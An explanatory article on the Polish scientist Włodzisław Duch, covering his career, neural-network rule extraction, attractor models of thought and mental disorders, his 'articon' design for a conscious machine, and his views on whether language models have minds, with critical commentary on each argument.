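# Włodzisław Duch on computational intelligence, machine consciousness and AI risk

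## Duch's career and his work on computational intelligence

Włodzisław Duch (born 1954) is a Polish scientist at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń. He trained as a quantum chemist, moved to neural networks in the early 1990s and later added brain research. Most of his technical work is in computational intelligence, a field that covers neural networks, fuzzy systems (which reason with degrees of truth), evolutionary methods (which repeatedly vary and select candidate solutions) and related learning techniques. Duch also argues that the mind is a product of brain dynamics and that a machine with the right organisation would have to claim to be conscious. He often comments in the Polish press on the future of AI.

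### From quantum chemistry to a ministry

According to Duch's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), he earned a master's degree at Toruń in 1977, a doctorate in quantum chemistry in 1980 and a habilitation, the Polish higher doctorate, in 1987. In between, he spent two years at the University of Southern California and held a fellowship at the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics near Munich.

Duch had begun to turn to neural networks by 1993, when he joined the European Neural Network Society. He spent part of 1995 at the Center for Neural Networks at King's College London, and in 1997 he received the title of professor in "theoretical physics and informatics". From 1998 to 2008 he ran a company, DuchSoft, and Fujitsu took over its data-mining program, GhostMiner. He has headed the university's Department of Informatics since 2000. He taught physics, programming and introductory cognitive science,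 which included philosophy of mind and neurobiology.

Duch co-edited the proceedings of the International Conference on Artificial Neural Networks (ICANN), held in Warsaw in September 2005. He served two terms as president of the European Neural Network Society between 2006 and 2011. Since 2013 he has headed the university's Neurocognitive Laboratory. That year he also began leading a large grant that supported research on how infants and children develop working memory and the ability to perceive speech sounds.

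From 22 April 2014 to 30 November 2015, Duch was undersecretary of state (a deputy minister) in Poland's Ministry of Science and Higher Education. For the last six months, he also chaired the board of the Polish-U.S. Fulbright Commission, which runs academic exchanges. Since 2020 he has led a university group on neuroinformatics and AI.

### Networks, language models and agents

An artificial neural network is a program made of many copies of one simple unit, loosely modelled on a nerve cell. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and gives a strong output if the sum passes a threshold. Units feed other units, usually in layers. The weights start out random and are set by training rather than by hand. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the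 error. After enough examples, the network can usually handle cases outside its training data. But everything it has learned is stored in the weights, and a reader can't understand what it has learned from a list of them.

A language model is a very large network of this kind. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of human writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It produces text by predicting a fragment, appending it and predicting the next one. Multimodal models also take in images, sound or video. An agent is usually a language model running in a loop with tools. Given a goal, it picks an action, such as searching the web or running code, receives the result, and picks the next action until the job is finished or has failed.

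Duch's own networks from around 2000 were tiny by comparison. Some had one or two units, and a hundred was a lot.

### A field defined by its problems

By the mid-2000s, at least ten journals had "computational intelligence" in their titles. In *What Is Computational Intelligence and Where Is It Going?*, Duch (2007) surveyed these journals and books on the subject to find out what the term meant. He mostly found lists of tools. The lists always included neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation, and editors added whatever was in fashion, such as wavelets, chaos or fractals. He called the oldest journal "good old-fashioned AI in disguise" and judged the field to be "more a bag of tricks than a solid branch of science".

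Duch objects to defining a science by its tools because no other science is defined that way. Physics studies nature, whatever instruments physicists use. A list of tools also excludes programs that should count, such as a chess program that outplays every human by searching through moves, because search is not on the list. And it encourages people who work with evolutionary algorithms to use them on every optimisation problem, even when mathematicians have better methods with proven convergence.

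Duch proposed defining computational intelligence as "a branch of science studying problems for which there are no effective computational algorithms". In the preprint, *What is Computational Intelligence and what could it become?*, the wording was "a branch of computer science", which is narrower than the published version. Some problems qualify because nobody can write down the steps for solving them, such as understanding a sentence or a visual scene. Others have known steps that are useless in practice because the problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that the running time of every known exact method can increase extremely fast as the problem grows. Brains routinely deal with both kinds of problem, and the field is open to any method that helps machines do the same, whichever discipline it comes from.

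One consequence is that AI becomes the part of computational intelligence concerned with reasoning, planning and language, where symbolic methods then worked best. The rest of the field dealt with perception and control. Wikipedia's AI portal at the time instead classed computational intelligence as a part of AI.

The definition gives the field an unstable boundary. It depends on the word "effective", so a problem leaves the field once someone finds a good algorithm for it. Duch more or less accepts this, since he writes that a problem with a straightforward numerical solution is of no interest to the field. The definition is more useful as advice about what to work on. Along these lines, he recalls a 1998 panel in Anchorage, Alaska, which concluded that the grand challenge for the non-AI side of the field was to build an artificial rat able to survive in a hostile environment.

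### Reading rules out of a trained network

People cannot read what a neural network has learned from its weights. Duch's most developed solution is rule extraction, which turns what a trained network has learned into a few logical rules that a person can read. He developed one method from 1996 onward with Rafał Adamczak and Krzysztof Grąbczewski in Toruń.

The method begins by giving every possible value of every attribute its own on/off input. "Odour is almond" is one input and "odour is foul" is another. Training then looks for the weights that minimise this cost:

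$$E(W)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{p}\sum_{k}\left(y_k^{(p)}-a_k^{(p)}\right)^2+\frac{\lambda_1}{2}\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,(W_{ij}-1)^2\,(W_{ij}+1)^2$$

Here $y_k^{(p)}$ is the right answer for output $k$ on training example $p$, $a_k^{(p)}$ is the network's answer, and the $W_{ij}$ are the weights. The sum over $p$ and $k$ is the ordinary squared error that any network of the period would be trained to minimise. The $\lambda_1$ sum adds a penalty for the size of each weight, so a weight that does little to reduce the error shrinks towards zero. The $\lambda_2$ sum is more unusual, with a product that is zero when a weight is exactly 0, +1 or −1 and positive everywhere else (about 0.14 for a weight of 0.5, and 36 for a weight of 2).

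Whoever trains the network increases $\lambda_1$ early to remove useless connections, and $\lambda_2$ later to push the remaining weights to whole numbers. Meanwhile, each unit's response gets steeper until its output is a plain yes or no. A person can then read the network from its weights and thresholds. A weight of 0 means that the attribute value is irrelevant, +1 means that it counts towards the class, and −1 means that it counts against it. The threshold sets how much evidence is needed. If the finished unit still misses some cases, a new unit is trained on them.

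The standard demonstration uses mushrooms. Jeff Schlimmer's *Mushroom Database* (1987) describes 8,124 samples by 22 attributes, and 51.8% of the samples are edible, so calling everything edible would be right about half the time. Duch sent the database's keepers a set of rules in February 1997, remarking that in the past year he had seen about ten papers extract "quite complex rules" from the same data. His own fit in four lines. A mushroom is poisonous if any of them holds:

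| Rule, added to those above it | Poisonous samples still missed | Accuracy on all samples |
|---|---|---|
| The odour is anything except almond, anise or none | 120 | 98.52% |
| The spore print is green | 48 | 99.41% |
| There is no odour, the stalk is scaly below the ring, and above the ring it is any colour but brown | 8 | 99.90% |
| The mushroom grows among leaves and has a white cap | 0 | 100% |

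A single unit can encode the odour rule with a weight of −1 on each of the inputs for almond, anise and no odour, weights of 0 on all other inputs, and a threshold of −0.5. A mushroom with one of those three odours gives a sum of −1, and the unit stays off. Any other smell gives 0, and the unit fires. Changing the weight on "spore print is green" to +1 lets the same unit encode the spore-print rule too, because a mushroom with green spores and one of those three odours then gives 0, and the unit fires.

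Duch, Setiono and Żurada (2004) report this progression in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding*. Only odour remains when $\lambda_1$ is large, and the green spore print is added when it is smaller. A second unit, trained on the 48 remaining cases, produces the other two rules, which cover 40 and 8 cases. Training on as little as 10% of the data produced the same rules, which is good evidence that they are not just an accident of fitting.

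The mushroom samples in this example are hypothetical, generated from descriptions of 23 species in a field guide, which warns that no simple rule for edibility exists. The rules therefore summarize one book and shouldn't be used to decide which mushrooms to eat. The task also didn't require a neural network. A decision tree (a sequence of yes/no questions) from Duch's own group also reached 100% accuracy with four rules, using five attributes where the network used six. A standard statistical method can separate the two classes perfectly too, but it doesn't show why some of the mushrooms are bad to eat, which was the purpose of the exercise.

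Duch's reasons for preferring readable rules are mostly practical. A model with thousands of adjustable numbers may fit noise. It may also behave absurdly on cases far from its training data, and nobody can check this in advance, which makes it a poor fit for medical use. Readable rules also expose faults in the data. For example, if someone fills gaps in patients' records with the average value for patients who have the same diagnosis, information about the diagnosis leaks into the records. A black-box model will then score very well in testing but may fail badly on new patients, whose diagnoses are not yet known. With readable rules, it is much easier to see when a model relies on the filled-in values.

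Duch was willing to accept lower accuracy in exchange for rules that people could interpret. His group worked on a 550-question personality test that clinical psychologists use, with more than a thousand cases each for women and men. On cases held back from training, crisp rules agreed with the psychologist's diagnosis 79–85% of the time and a neural network 93–95%. Duch and his colleagues still wrote that the rules "certainly are most useful", because a psychologist could attach a written interpretation to each one.

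Sometimes using rules did not reduce accuracy. On a set of thyroid screening records, a handful of rules made 22 errors in 3,428 test cases, less than half the error rate of the best neural networks. Duch and his colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that doctors who have to label people sick or healthy may themselves use fixed intervals on the blood tests. The rules would then have done well because they recovered the labelling procedure, which slightly weakens the case for the method.

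Crisp rules work poorly when the border between classes is slanted or curved. If each case is a point in a space with one axis per attribute, a crisp rule marks off a box with sides parallel to the axes. A few rules can exactly describe classes that fit in such boxes, but a slanted or curved border takes many small boxes to cover, and a long list of rules is no easier to understand than the network's weights. This happened with data on 536 Japanese patients who had one of four liver and bile-duct disorders. The network method needed 49 rules and classified 63.2% of the test cases correctly. Decision trees reached 68–75% with about a hundred rules. The data turned out to contain 26 pairs of identical records, perhaps from repeat tests on the same people.

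IF-THEN rules can't describe a modern network for a more basic reason. Each rule needs a condition based on a named input, such as odour or a hormone level. A language model's inputs can't serve as conditions because they are fragments of text whose significance depends on all the fragments around them.

### Similarity, meta-learning and whole minds

When logical rules described data poorly, Duch's group classified new cases by comparing them with stored examples. In this approach, called similarity-based learning, a program measures how far a new case lies from stored cases and gives it the label of the nearest ones, so the explanation takes the form "this patient resembles that one". Duch, Adamczak and colleagues, in *Extraction of knowledge from data using Computational Intelligence methods*, list this beside logical rules and visualisation as a way of explaining data. It can work with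 very few stored cases. On a well-known set of 699 breast-tumour samples, distance from one typical malignant case was enough to classify 97.3% correctly. But somebody has to choose the measure of distance, the number of neighbours, the attributes and the stored cases. Meta-learning automates these choices with a search, which can start from the simplest version, try each possible change, keep whichever helps most and repeat. The choices can make a large difference. On the liver data, a nearest-neighbour method with a well-chosen distance and fewer attributes reached 83.4%, far above any set of rules. In 2007 Duch called meta-learning systems that could match the best specialised methods "a great challenge" for the field. The danger is that a search over enough combinations will find one that fits the test cases by luck. Duch and colleagues found that researchers in an earlier study of the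 same liver patients had picked their best network by looking at the test results.

In 2008 Duch, Richard Oentaryo and Michel Pasquier published a review of cognitive architectures, programs meant to combine memory, learning, perception and reasoning in one system. The review sorts these systems by how they organise memory and how they learn, as does Duch's Polish-language *Architektury kognitywne, czyli jak zbudować sztuczny umysł* ("Cognitive architectures, or how to build an artificial mind"). Symbolic architectures store explicit statements and rules and reason over them. Emergent architectures pass signals through a network of many interacting elements, whose activity produces states that a person can interpret as symbols. Hybrid architectures combine the two approaches. Duch was unimpressed by the results of purely symbolic systems. His main example is Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense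 knowledge begun in 1984. It had taken over 600 person-years of work and held more than 300,000 concepts, but its maker's website listed only one real application. Duch also left open whether any cognitive architecture running on a conventional computer could match a brain.

Large trained networks have since made much of this out of date. In 2007 Duch thought that meaningful conversation required a very large knowledge base and an efficient way of searching it, and that methods based on vectors (lists of numbers) and similarity could not yet replace elaborate symbolic structures in reasoning. Language models, which compute entirely with vectors, now converse, write programs and prove theorems without anyone having entered their knowledge by hand. Duch had allowed that methods from the perception side of his field might one day take over AI's problems, as they since have. He was less accurate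 in expecting that images, speech, text and medical signals would each continue to need highly specialised methods for top performance, because large networks trained on a great deal of data now handle most of them. His three-way classification has held up better. An agent that combines a language model with a database, a calculator and a written plan is recognisably a hybrid architecture, though almost all of its ability comes from the network.

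## Mind as brain dynamics and a design for a conscious machine

Duch bases his design for a conscious machine on his view of the brain as a system whose activity never stops changing. He treats a thought as a pattern, called an attractor, in which that activity settles briefly before moving on.

### How a network settles

A network's state is the activity of all its units at one instant, and it changes as the units send each other signals. Khona and Fiete, in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021), define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The states that flow to an attractor make up its basin. If a network has several attractors, its starting state determines which one it reaches.

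The physicist John Hopfield described a standard example in 1982, which Duch uses in *What can AI teach us about intelligence?* (2025) to introduce the idea. Every unit has the value +1 or −1, a weight $w_{ij}$ connects every pair of units, and each state has an "energy":

$$E=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}\,x_i\,x_j$$

A unit flips only if that lowers the energy, so the network settles into a state where no single flip would lower it further. Training sets the weights so that each memory is one of these states.

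A network of three units illustrates this. To store the pattern (+1, +1, −1), each weight is set to the product of the two values it connects, which gives $w_{12}=+1$, $w_{13}=-1$ and $w_{23}=-1$. The stored pattern has an energy of −3, and flipping the middle unit raises it to +1. The other two units now send the middle unit a total signal of +2, so it flips back, and the network has recovered the memory from a damaged version. The inverse pattern (−1, −1, +1) also has an energy of −3, so the eight possible states divide into two basins of four.

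A brain that settled like this permanently would keep having the same thought. Noise or a new stimulus can push a network out of a basin. Neurons also become less active after firing for a while, so the pattern they were sustaining fades.

### Thoughts as a shadow of neurodynamics

Duch's favourite illustration is a simulated network that learned to read 40 words. In *Kurt Lewin, psychological constructs and sources of brain cognitive activity*, Duch (2017) describes the network's three main layers, for spelling, sound and meaning. The meaning layer has 140 units, each standing for a small feature of a concept. When the network receives a written word, activity in this layer moves to the pattern for that word, stays close to it for a while, and then jumps to the pattern for another word, usually one that shares a few features. Each pattern reached also activates the sound layer, so the network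 produces a string of words with no further input. Duch offers this as a model of the stream of thought.

The 140 activity levels can serve as coordinates, so each state is a point in a 140-dimensional space. A concept is then a region of this space, and thinking is a path from region to region. The jumps between regions are too quick to activate any word, so they have no reportable meaning, and a description of thinking in words leaves them out.

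Duch calls inner life "a shadow" of neurodynamics, a phrase he used in a 1997 paper and repeated in *Brain-Inspired Conscious Computing Architecture* (2005). A shadow follows the shape of an object but has fewer dimensions. Similarly, a psychological description follows brain activity but omits most of its detail. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that brain science would eliminate most everyday concepts of the mind. Duch calls this "highly doubtful" because a coarse description can sometimes be more informative than a fine one.

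Matching activity to meaning is easier in the reading model than in a living brain because the model's units are labeled. In a brain, researchers have to discover which patterns go with which thoughts, and Duch described their ability to extract meaning from brain signals as limited.

### Two uses of the idea

Duch has used attractors to explain why some autistic people find it hard to shift attention. He hypothesizes that the difficulty comes from faulty leak channels, pores in a neuron's membrane that help an active neuron return to rest. If they work poorly, neurons keep firing, attractor basins become deep and narrow, and attention gets stuck. If they work too strongly, basins become shallow and attention jumps around, as in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

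He and his colleagues tested this on the reading model by changing the parameter that controls how fast neurons tire. Its normal value is 0.01, and Duch used 0.005 for autism and 0.02 for ADHD. In *Computational Approach to Understanding Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Duch, Nowak and colleagues (2012) show that the network visited five basins with the normal setting, three with the autism setting and nine with the ADHD setting.

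A second model simulated a laboratory task in which a box on a screen brightens and a target then appears in the same place or elsewhere. People typically take about 370 milliseconds to respond without a useful cue, 20 less when the cue is right and 20 more when it is wrong. In *Autism and ADHD*, Duch, Dobosz and Mikołajewski found that halving the influence of early vision on spatial attention tripled the extra delay from a wrong cue. Stronger connections within the attention layers also lengthened it. But changing the maximum flow through the leak channels made little difference across most of the range they tried, and beyond that it slowed every kind of trial. So several faults can produce sticky attention in these models, and the leak channel isn't always the important one. Duch thinks this variety supports his account, since it would explain why each gene linked to autism accounts for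 so few cases.

These simulations do not show that autistic people have faulty leak channels. The researchers chose settings that would trap the network, and called the result autism because it resembled some of the symptoms. They also described the network in the cueing task as "too simple" to show the full range of attractor behaviour. In *Neural network modelling of the influence of channelopathies on reflex visual attention*, Gravier, Quek and Duch (2016) compared a later model with studies of autistic children and found its timings consistent with them. But with a distractor present, the network with faulty channels had fewer failures to shift attention than the healthy one, which would be unexpected if faulty channels simply made attention stick.

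Researchers also disagree about the behaviour the model is meant to explain. *Attentional Disengagement and the Locus Coeruleus* describes slow shifts of attention in autism, from infancy to adulthood, whose mechanism is unknown. *Influence of a Short‐Term Attention Intervention on the Attentional Skills of Toddlers* reports that studies have found the delay in children under two but not in older children. If the delay usually fades by the age of two, a permanent fault in the neurons can't be the whole explanation.

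The other example is Duch's 2021 paper in the journal *Patterns* on how conspiracy beliefs form. Kopczyńska sets out the mechanism in *Memetics and neural models of conspiracy theories*, an article for Duch's university. A frightening event temporarily makes the brain's connections easier to change. If a simple explanation then brings sudden relief, the connections quickly stop changing, and whatever associations had formed by then, including accidental ones, freeze. Several attractors merge into one large basin, which Duch calls a "sink". Unrelated observations fall into it, and each visit strengthens it, so a counterargument on the same subject may lead the believer back to the belief.

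Duch's 2025 slides illustrate this with a growing neural gas, a program that scatters nodes through a set of data points, pulls them towards the data and links neighbours. The nodes stand for brain states and the links for associations. The network takes the shape of the data when learning goes well, but learning too fast distorts it.

The simulation shows that fast learning followed by a sudden freeze can distort a simple network's map of its data. It didn't study believers, so we can't infer from it whether real conspiracy beliefs start this way, or how often. Duch told Kopczyńska that he planned no experiments on people, partly because deliberately confusing them would be unethical, and that more complex models were needed before anyone could compare predictions with brain scans or behaviour. Other modellers have collected data from people. In *Conspiracy beliefs and perceptual inference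 in times of political uncertainty*, Leclercq, Szaffarczyk and colleagues (2024) gave large groups in three politically polarised countries a questionnaire on conspiracy beliefs and a test using an image that can be seen in two ways. They then used a different computational model to relate the answers to changes in perception.

### The articon

The 2005 paper, which Duch (2003) had already released as a preprint, applies the same picture to machines. Alan Turing had set aside "Can machines think?" as too ambiguous, and Duch does the same with "Can artificial systems be conscious?". He asks instead which systems may claim to be conscious, and whether there are strong arguments against their claims.

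Duch considers a machine's claim to be conscious justified only if it comes from the right kind of inner process. A computer programmed to print "I am conscious" doesn't meet this condition, because nothing in it corresponds to the words. He therefore specifies a machine, the articon (from "artificial consciousness"), whose reports would describe its own physical states.

An articon consists of many modules, some for handling sensory input, some for controlling movement and some for storing associations. Each module resonates, meaning it responds strongly when incoming activity matches a pattern it has learned. Duch takes this idea from Stephen Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory, in which sensory signals and expectations from memory reinforce each other when they match. An active module adds its pattern to the system's overall state, which in turn excites other modules.

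Working memory holds the few patterns that win this competition at a given moment, and every module can use them. The last part is an interpreter that recognises these patterns, attaches words to them and produces a running commentary. The commentary is always rough, because a string of separate words can't capture a continuous flow of activity.

Duch's example is a rat that finds a new food. It smells the food, tastes a little, and has a fraction of a second to swallow it or spit it out.

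1. The taste excites modules in the part of the cortex that handles taste, and their pattern enters working memory.
2. The pattern spreads through the brain and acts as a search request. Memories of similar tastes resonate with it.
3. An answer forms, which Duch puts as "bad associations! probably poison! spit!", and the rat spits.
4. Emotional centres release chemicals that make the cortex learn faster, so that the rat will remember the food, its smell and the place.
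5. The body reacts to clear out the poison. Signals from the gut and the blood return to working memory and combine into a fairly unique pattern.

If the rat sees the food again, part of that last pattern returns, and the rat stays away. Duch then asks what the rat would say if it could comment on the episode, and what an articon would say if it had learned from the same experiences and controlled the rat's body. Both would be describing a real state with its own associations and effects on behaviour. He thinks the articon would have to describe it as a feeling.

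"Have to" is too strong for the design as Duch describes it, because the interpreter attaches words that the system has learned, so its reports depend on its vocabulary. Duch expects an articon with a burned sensor to report pain and complain until someone repairs the damage. An articon that had only heard engineers talk might report a temperature fault in the left arm from the same inner state. Both reports would be justified in Duch's sense, but only the report of pain would be a claim to experience.

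### Qualia as interpreted states

Duch identifies qualia, the felt qualities of experience, with fairly stable patterns of excitation in the brain that record how brain and body react to something. The brain interprets each pattern through memory, which gives the pattern its particular character. Seeing a certain red brings up blood in one case and a nice handbag in another, and without memory nobody could tell the feeling of one colour from another. He calls qualia that are independent of cognition "philosophical fiction".

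His evidence comes from cases where the input stays similar while the experience changes. In habituation, people stop hearing a constant sound, such as the hum of a fridge, although it still reaches their ears. In skill learning, drivers are acutely aware of every gear change at first but hardly notice them with experience. Duch denies that anything moves from a conscious part of the mind to an unconscious one. While the learner is making mistakes, the results have to enter working memory to be compared with what was intended. Once the results reliably match expectations, they lose the competition for working memory, and a few specialised modules run the task alone.

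Duch's most striking example is pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows certain brain injuries. He attributes it to damage to an area that gives meaning to touch, and argues that pain without interpretation would have very different qualia, since we would not know where it was or how to react. He also makes the stronger claim that there are no pain qualia without cognitive interpretation. The condition doesn't support that claim, because people who have it usually still feel something they call pain. They recognise a pinprick as painful but don't mind it.

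The evidence from habituation has a similar gap. People often notice when a fridge stops humming, which suggests that the brain was still tracking the sound. The experience may have vanished, as Duch says, or it may have continued faintly after people stopped attending to it and remembering it. The evidence does show that memory and attention strongly affect what people report feeling. This is a problem for theories that explain consciousness by quantum effects or a soul. Duch points out that such theories do not explain why smell feels different from sight or why a feeling fades with practice.

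### The Chinese room and the resonance test

John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980, is the best-known argument against understanding in computers. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English for matching Chinese characters by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to produce answers that convince them that he understands Chinese, although he doesn't. Since a computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

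Duch agrees with much of this argument. He writes that an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to its input, has "nothing inside" however clever it looks. But he has three replies to anyone who uses the argument against an articon.

Duch first argues that the Chinese room is not a test, because its result is always negative. A person who shrank and walked around inside a human brain would find cells acting on one another but no understanding. Leibniz made the same point in 1714 about a visitor to a thinking machine the size of a mill. The argument works against anyone who concludes that a system lacks understanding because they looked inside and found none. It is weaker against Searle, who accepts that brains understand and was arguing about what programs can do.

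Duch's second reply distinguishes the feeling of understanding from the ability to understand. He thinks the feeling signals that the brain is ready for more information. Some drugs produce it in people who then can't answer questions correctly, and people sometimes answer correctly without it. So Searle's report that he has no sense of understanding Chinese doesn't settle whether understanding is present.

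Third, Duch complains that Searle never says how an observer could recognise understanding in a machine or an alien. He proposes a resonance test, which changes the thought experiment so that the person in the room watches an articon's working memory as a flow of images while it answers questions in Chinese. The rule book now explains which past observations gave rise to each image. After a while the observer's brain may begin to follow the flow, giving the observer a sense of what the conversation is about. If an articon passed both this test and the Turing test, which is based on a machine's conversation, Duch sees "no reason to reject its claims" to understand and to be conscious.

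Duch calls this state cognitive resonance and gives a necessary condition for it. Suppose attractor $A_1$ in brain $B_1$ is related to other attractors $A_{1i}$, and attractor $A_2$ in brain $B_2$ is related to other attractors $A_{2i}$. The relations between $A_1$ and the $A_{1i}$, and the transitions within their network, must roughly match those in $B_2$. The two patterns of activity needn't look alike. Lemon might excite completely different cells in two people, but in both brains its attractor would be close to the one for lime, far from the one for chocolate, and lead to a watering mouth. If an interaction then brings both brains into their matching states, each can understand the other's experience from the inside. Resonance works best within a family or culture and less well with animals, whose brains and senses differ from ours.

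The resonance test relies on giving the observer a feeling of understanding, which he had just argued in his second reply is an unreliable sign of real understanding. The formal condition is better because researchers could in principle check it by measuring both systems, but it compares only their structure. Two systems could have the same pattern of relations while one felt something different from the other, or felt nothing, unless having the structure is all there is to having the feeling.

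### Does the claim show that there is experience?

Whether structure is enough is also the point on which the whole argument turns. Duch shows, more or less, that an articon would say that it has experiences and that its statements would refer to real physical states. The objection is that a machine with no experience could say the same for the same reasons. Write $C$ for "the machine claims experience" and $X$ for "the machine has experience". The claim changes the odds of experience like this:

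$$\frac{P(X\mid C)}{P(\neg X\mid C)}=\frac{P(C\mid X)}{P(C\mid \neg X)}\times\frac{P(X)}{P(\neg X)}$$

If the design guarantees that an articon will make the claim, both probabilities in the middle fraction are 1 and the odds don't change. The claim therefore becomes weaker evidence as Duch's case that an articon must make it gets stronger.

This is a version of what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem, the problem of explaining why any of this processing comes with a feeling when it could apparently go on without one. Chalmers's example is a zombie, a being that functions exactly like a person but feels nothing.

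Duch mentions zombies only once, when he asks why people aren't zombies, and he never argues directly against the example, but his account of qualia implies an answer. If qualia are physical states interpreted by memory, a system that has and interprets those states already has qualia, so a zombie articon would be as impossible as water without H₂O. Duch does directly discuss Frank Jackson's famous example of Mary, a scientist who knows everything about colour vision but has never seen red. When she finally sees it, Duch says, her brain enters a state it was never in before, and being in that state is the new experience. Her earlier knowledge was a description, and describing a brain state doesn't put a brain into it.

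That position is coherent and, for anyone who accepts it, a complete answer. But the argument then depends on the identity between qualia and physical states, and the claim adds nothing. Duch supports the identity by showing how closely feelings follow memory and attention. Someone who believes in the hard problem can accept all of this and still ask why there are feelings at all. Duch leaves open whether something about experience remains to be explained.

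Duch asked for strong arguments against an articon's claim to be conscious. The hard problem isn't one, since it applies equally to other people's claims. We believe other people partly because their brains are like ours, and Duch wants to apply the same reasoning to machines with a similar organisation. That makes it unreasonable to dismiss an articon's claim outright, but it doesn't establish that the articon is conscious. A later set of lecture slides, *Selected topics in cognitive neuroscience and biomodeling*, has a looser version, in which any system with internal states that is complex enough to comment on them "will claim that it's conscious". This version doesn't require a brain-like organisation, so the comparison with other people is much weaker.

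### Why an ordinary computer won't do

Duch said in 2005 that an articon could not run on a von Neumann computer, the ordinary kind, in which a processor carries out stored instructions on data held in a separate memory. In a brain or an articon, each state grows out of the previous one through associations, and traces of related memories colour it. In a conventional computer, an instruction changes the contents of a register, and Duch calls registers "dead". He thinks even SOAR, a rule-based program whose data flow somewhat resembles the articon's, has no qualia-like states. He suggested building articons from silicon circuits that imitate neurons with continuously varying signals.

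This brings him closer to Searle than he seems to notice. Duch finds it absurd that a detailed simulation of every neuron could lack understanding, and insists that a system's organisation matters more than what its parts are made of. But a von Neumann computer can run such a simulation, and his own attractor networks ran on ordinary computers. If a simulated attractor counts as a real one, he has no basis for restricting the hardware. If it doesn't, running the right program is not enough, as Searle concluded. Duch compares the articon to the solar system, which in a sense computes the planets' orbits by containing the planets themselves, and he leaves open how far digital technology could imitate the processes an articon needs.

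## His view of consciousness in language models

In 2005 Duch thought that a conscious machine would need special hardware. Language models running on digital chips have since learned to hold conversations, and he now calls the agents that companies build from them "digital intelligent beings", meaning that they are more than tools. He argues that the brain's complexity keeps it alive and isn't needed for intelligence, that AI models already show language, imagination, intuition and distinct personalities, and that systems able to reflect on themselves are becoming a new form of being.

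### Complexity for staying alive

Duch disagrees with people who assume that nothing can surpass human intelligence because the brain is the most complex structure known. He says the complexity of our cells "is necessary for sustaining life, not for achieving intelligence", and that AI has none of the limitations of biological brains (*In the World Academy of Artificial Consciousness*, Nicolaus Copernicus University news item, autumn 2025).

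This point has some merit. Unlike a unit in an artificial network, a neuron has to feed and repair itself. In Duch's own model of autism, a single number represented a neuron's leak channels, which shows how much biology a simulation can leave out.

Duch's main evidence is that programs overtook people at chess and Go and then learned language well enough to pass the Turing test. He points this out in the abstract of a lecture for 16 March 2026, *Czego możemy się nauczyć o mózgu z modeli AI* ("What we can learn about the brain from AI models") (Duch, 2026). This is good evidence about intelligence, but he also makes the bigger claim that a *mind* can arise without the brain's complexity. A chess program can't support that claim unless playing chess well is enough for having a mind. The University of Białystok's *Lecture by Prof. Włodzisław Duch, PhD* (2026), which announces a talk for 11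 March, covers only intelligence and leaves open whether brains have some feature that electronic and photonic systems will never achieve.

In the March abstract Duch also says that models form different personalities, which reflect the minds of the people talking to them. In *Digital Intelligent Beings*, his slides for a conference in Rome that July, Duch (2025) presents an experiment by Takata, Masumori and Ikegami which suggests that different personalities can form without people. Ten language-model agents moved around a 50-by-50 grid and exchanged messages. They came to differ in behaviour, memory and personality, and began to discuss hills and caves that did not exist.

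### Intuition and creativity

When Duch says that models have intuition and creativity, he is using definitions from his 2007 paper *Intuition, Insight, Imagination and Creativity*, which he still cites. The paper defines intuition as judgement by similarity in cases where the border between categories is too complicated for logical rules. A doctor who sees at once that a patient resembles an earlier one, but can't say why, is using intuition in this sense. The nearest-neighbour program that beat every set of rules on the Japanese liver data was also using it.

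He used the invention of new words to explain creativity. A network first learns how existing words are put together. Its associations then combine fragments of words into candidates, and a filter keeps the most interesting ones. To name a light running shoe, for example, such a program might start from "stride", "air" and "feather" and produce "airfeath", "strifea" and "stridair". The filter would drop the first two as awkward and keep the third, which is easy to pronounce and suggests running and lightness. Psychologists call this blind variation and selective retention.

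Duch's example of intuition in a modern network is a chess network with 270 million parameters that reached grandmaster level in 2024. It picks moves without looking ahead, much as people do in blitz chess. It learned from positions scored by a conventional program that does look ahead, so its intuition was in part a compressed record of another player's search, as is arguably true of human masters' intuition.

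By this account, a plain language model has only half of what creativity requires. In slides from May 2024, *Zrozumieć, jak działa mózg* ("Understanding how the brain works"), Duch (2024) said that language models work by association, confabulate and need logical filtering. He expected the filtering to come from AI based on rules and symbols. By July 2025 he was describing models that reason in steps, with associations guiding a search through possible solutions. In practice, the filtering is done largely by the network itself, helped by outside checks such as running the code it writes.

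It is fairly easy to show that models have intuition and creativity under these definitions. But this is not evidence about whether they experience anything, because a program can generate candidates and discard the bad ones with or without feeling.

### The stochastic parrot

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that these models string together likely words with no intention to communicate, no model of the world and no idea of the reader's state of mind.

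Duch's best answer is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello to continue each list with a legal move. The training data didn't include the rules or any description of the board. The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, which could recover the position of the pieces from the first network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. The first network had built a model of the board because that was the most compact way to account for the lists. Duch concludes that it "perceives what appears in its imagery".

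The experiment refutes the claim that predicting the next item can never produce a model of what the items are about. But the word "perceives" goes further than the evidence, which shows only that the network represents the board and uses that representation. An Othello board is also a very small world that a list of moves describes completely.

Duch also cites a test in which Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues put ten philosophical questions to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and to a version of GPT-3 trained further on his writings, then asked people to pick Dennett's answer out of five. Twenty-five experts on Dennett were right 51% of the time and 98 ordinary participants 24%, compared with 20% for guessing. Duch argues that if Dennett was intelligent, then models can do at least some intelligent things. But on Bender and Gebru's account, a model trained on Dennett's writings would also be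 expected to parrot him very well, and the experts still did far better than chance. The much harder problems that models now solve, many with no published answer to copy, are stronger evidence for Duch's view.

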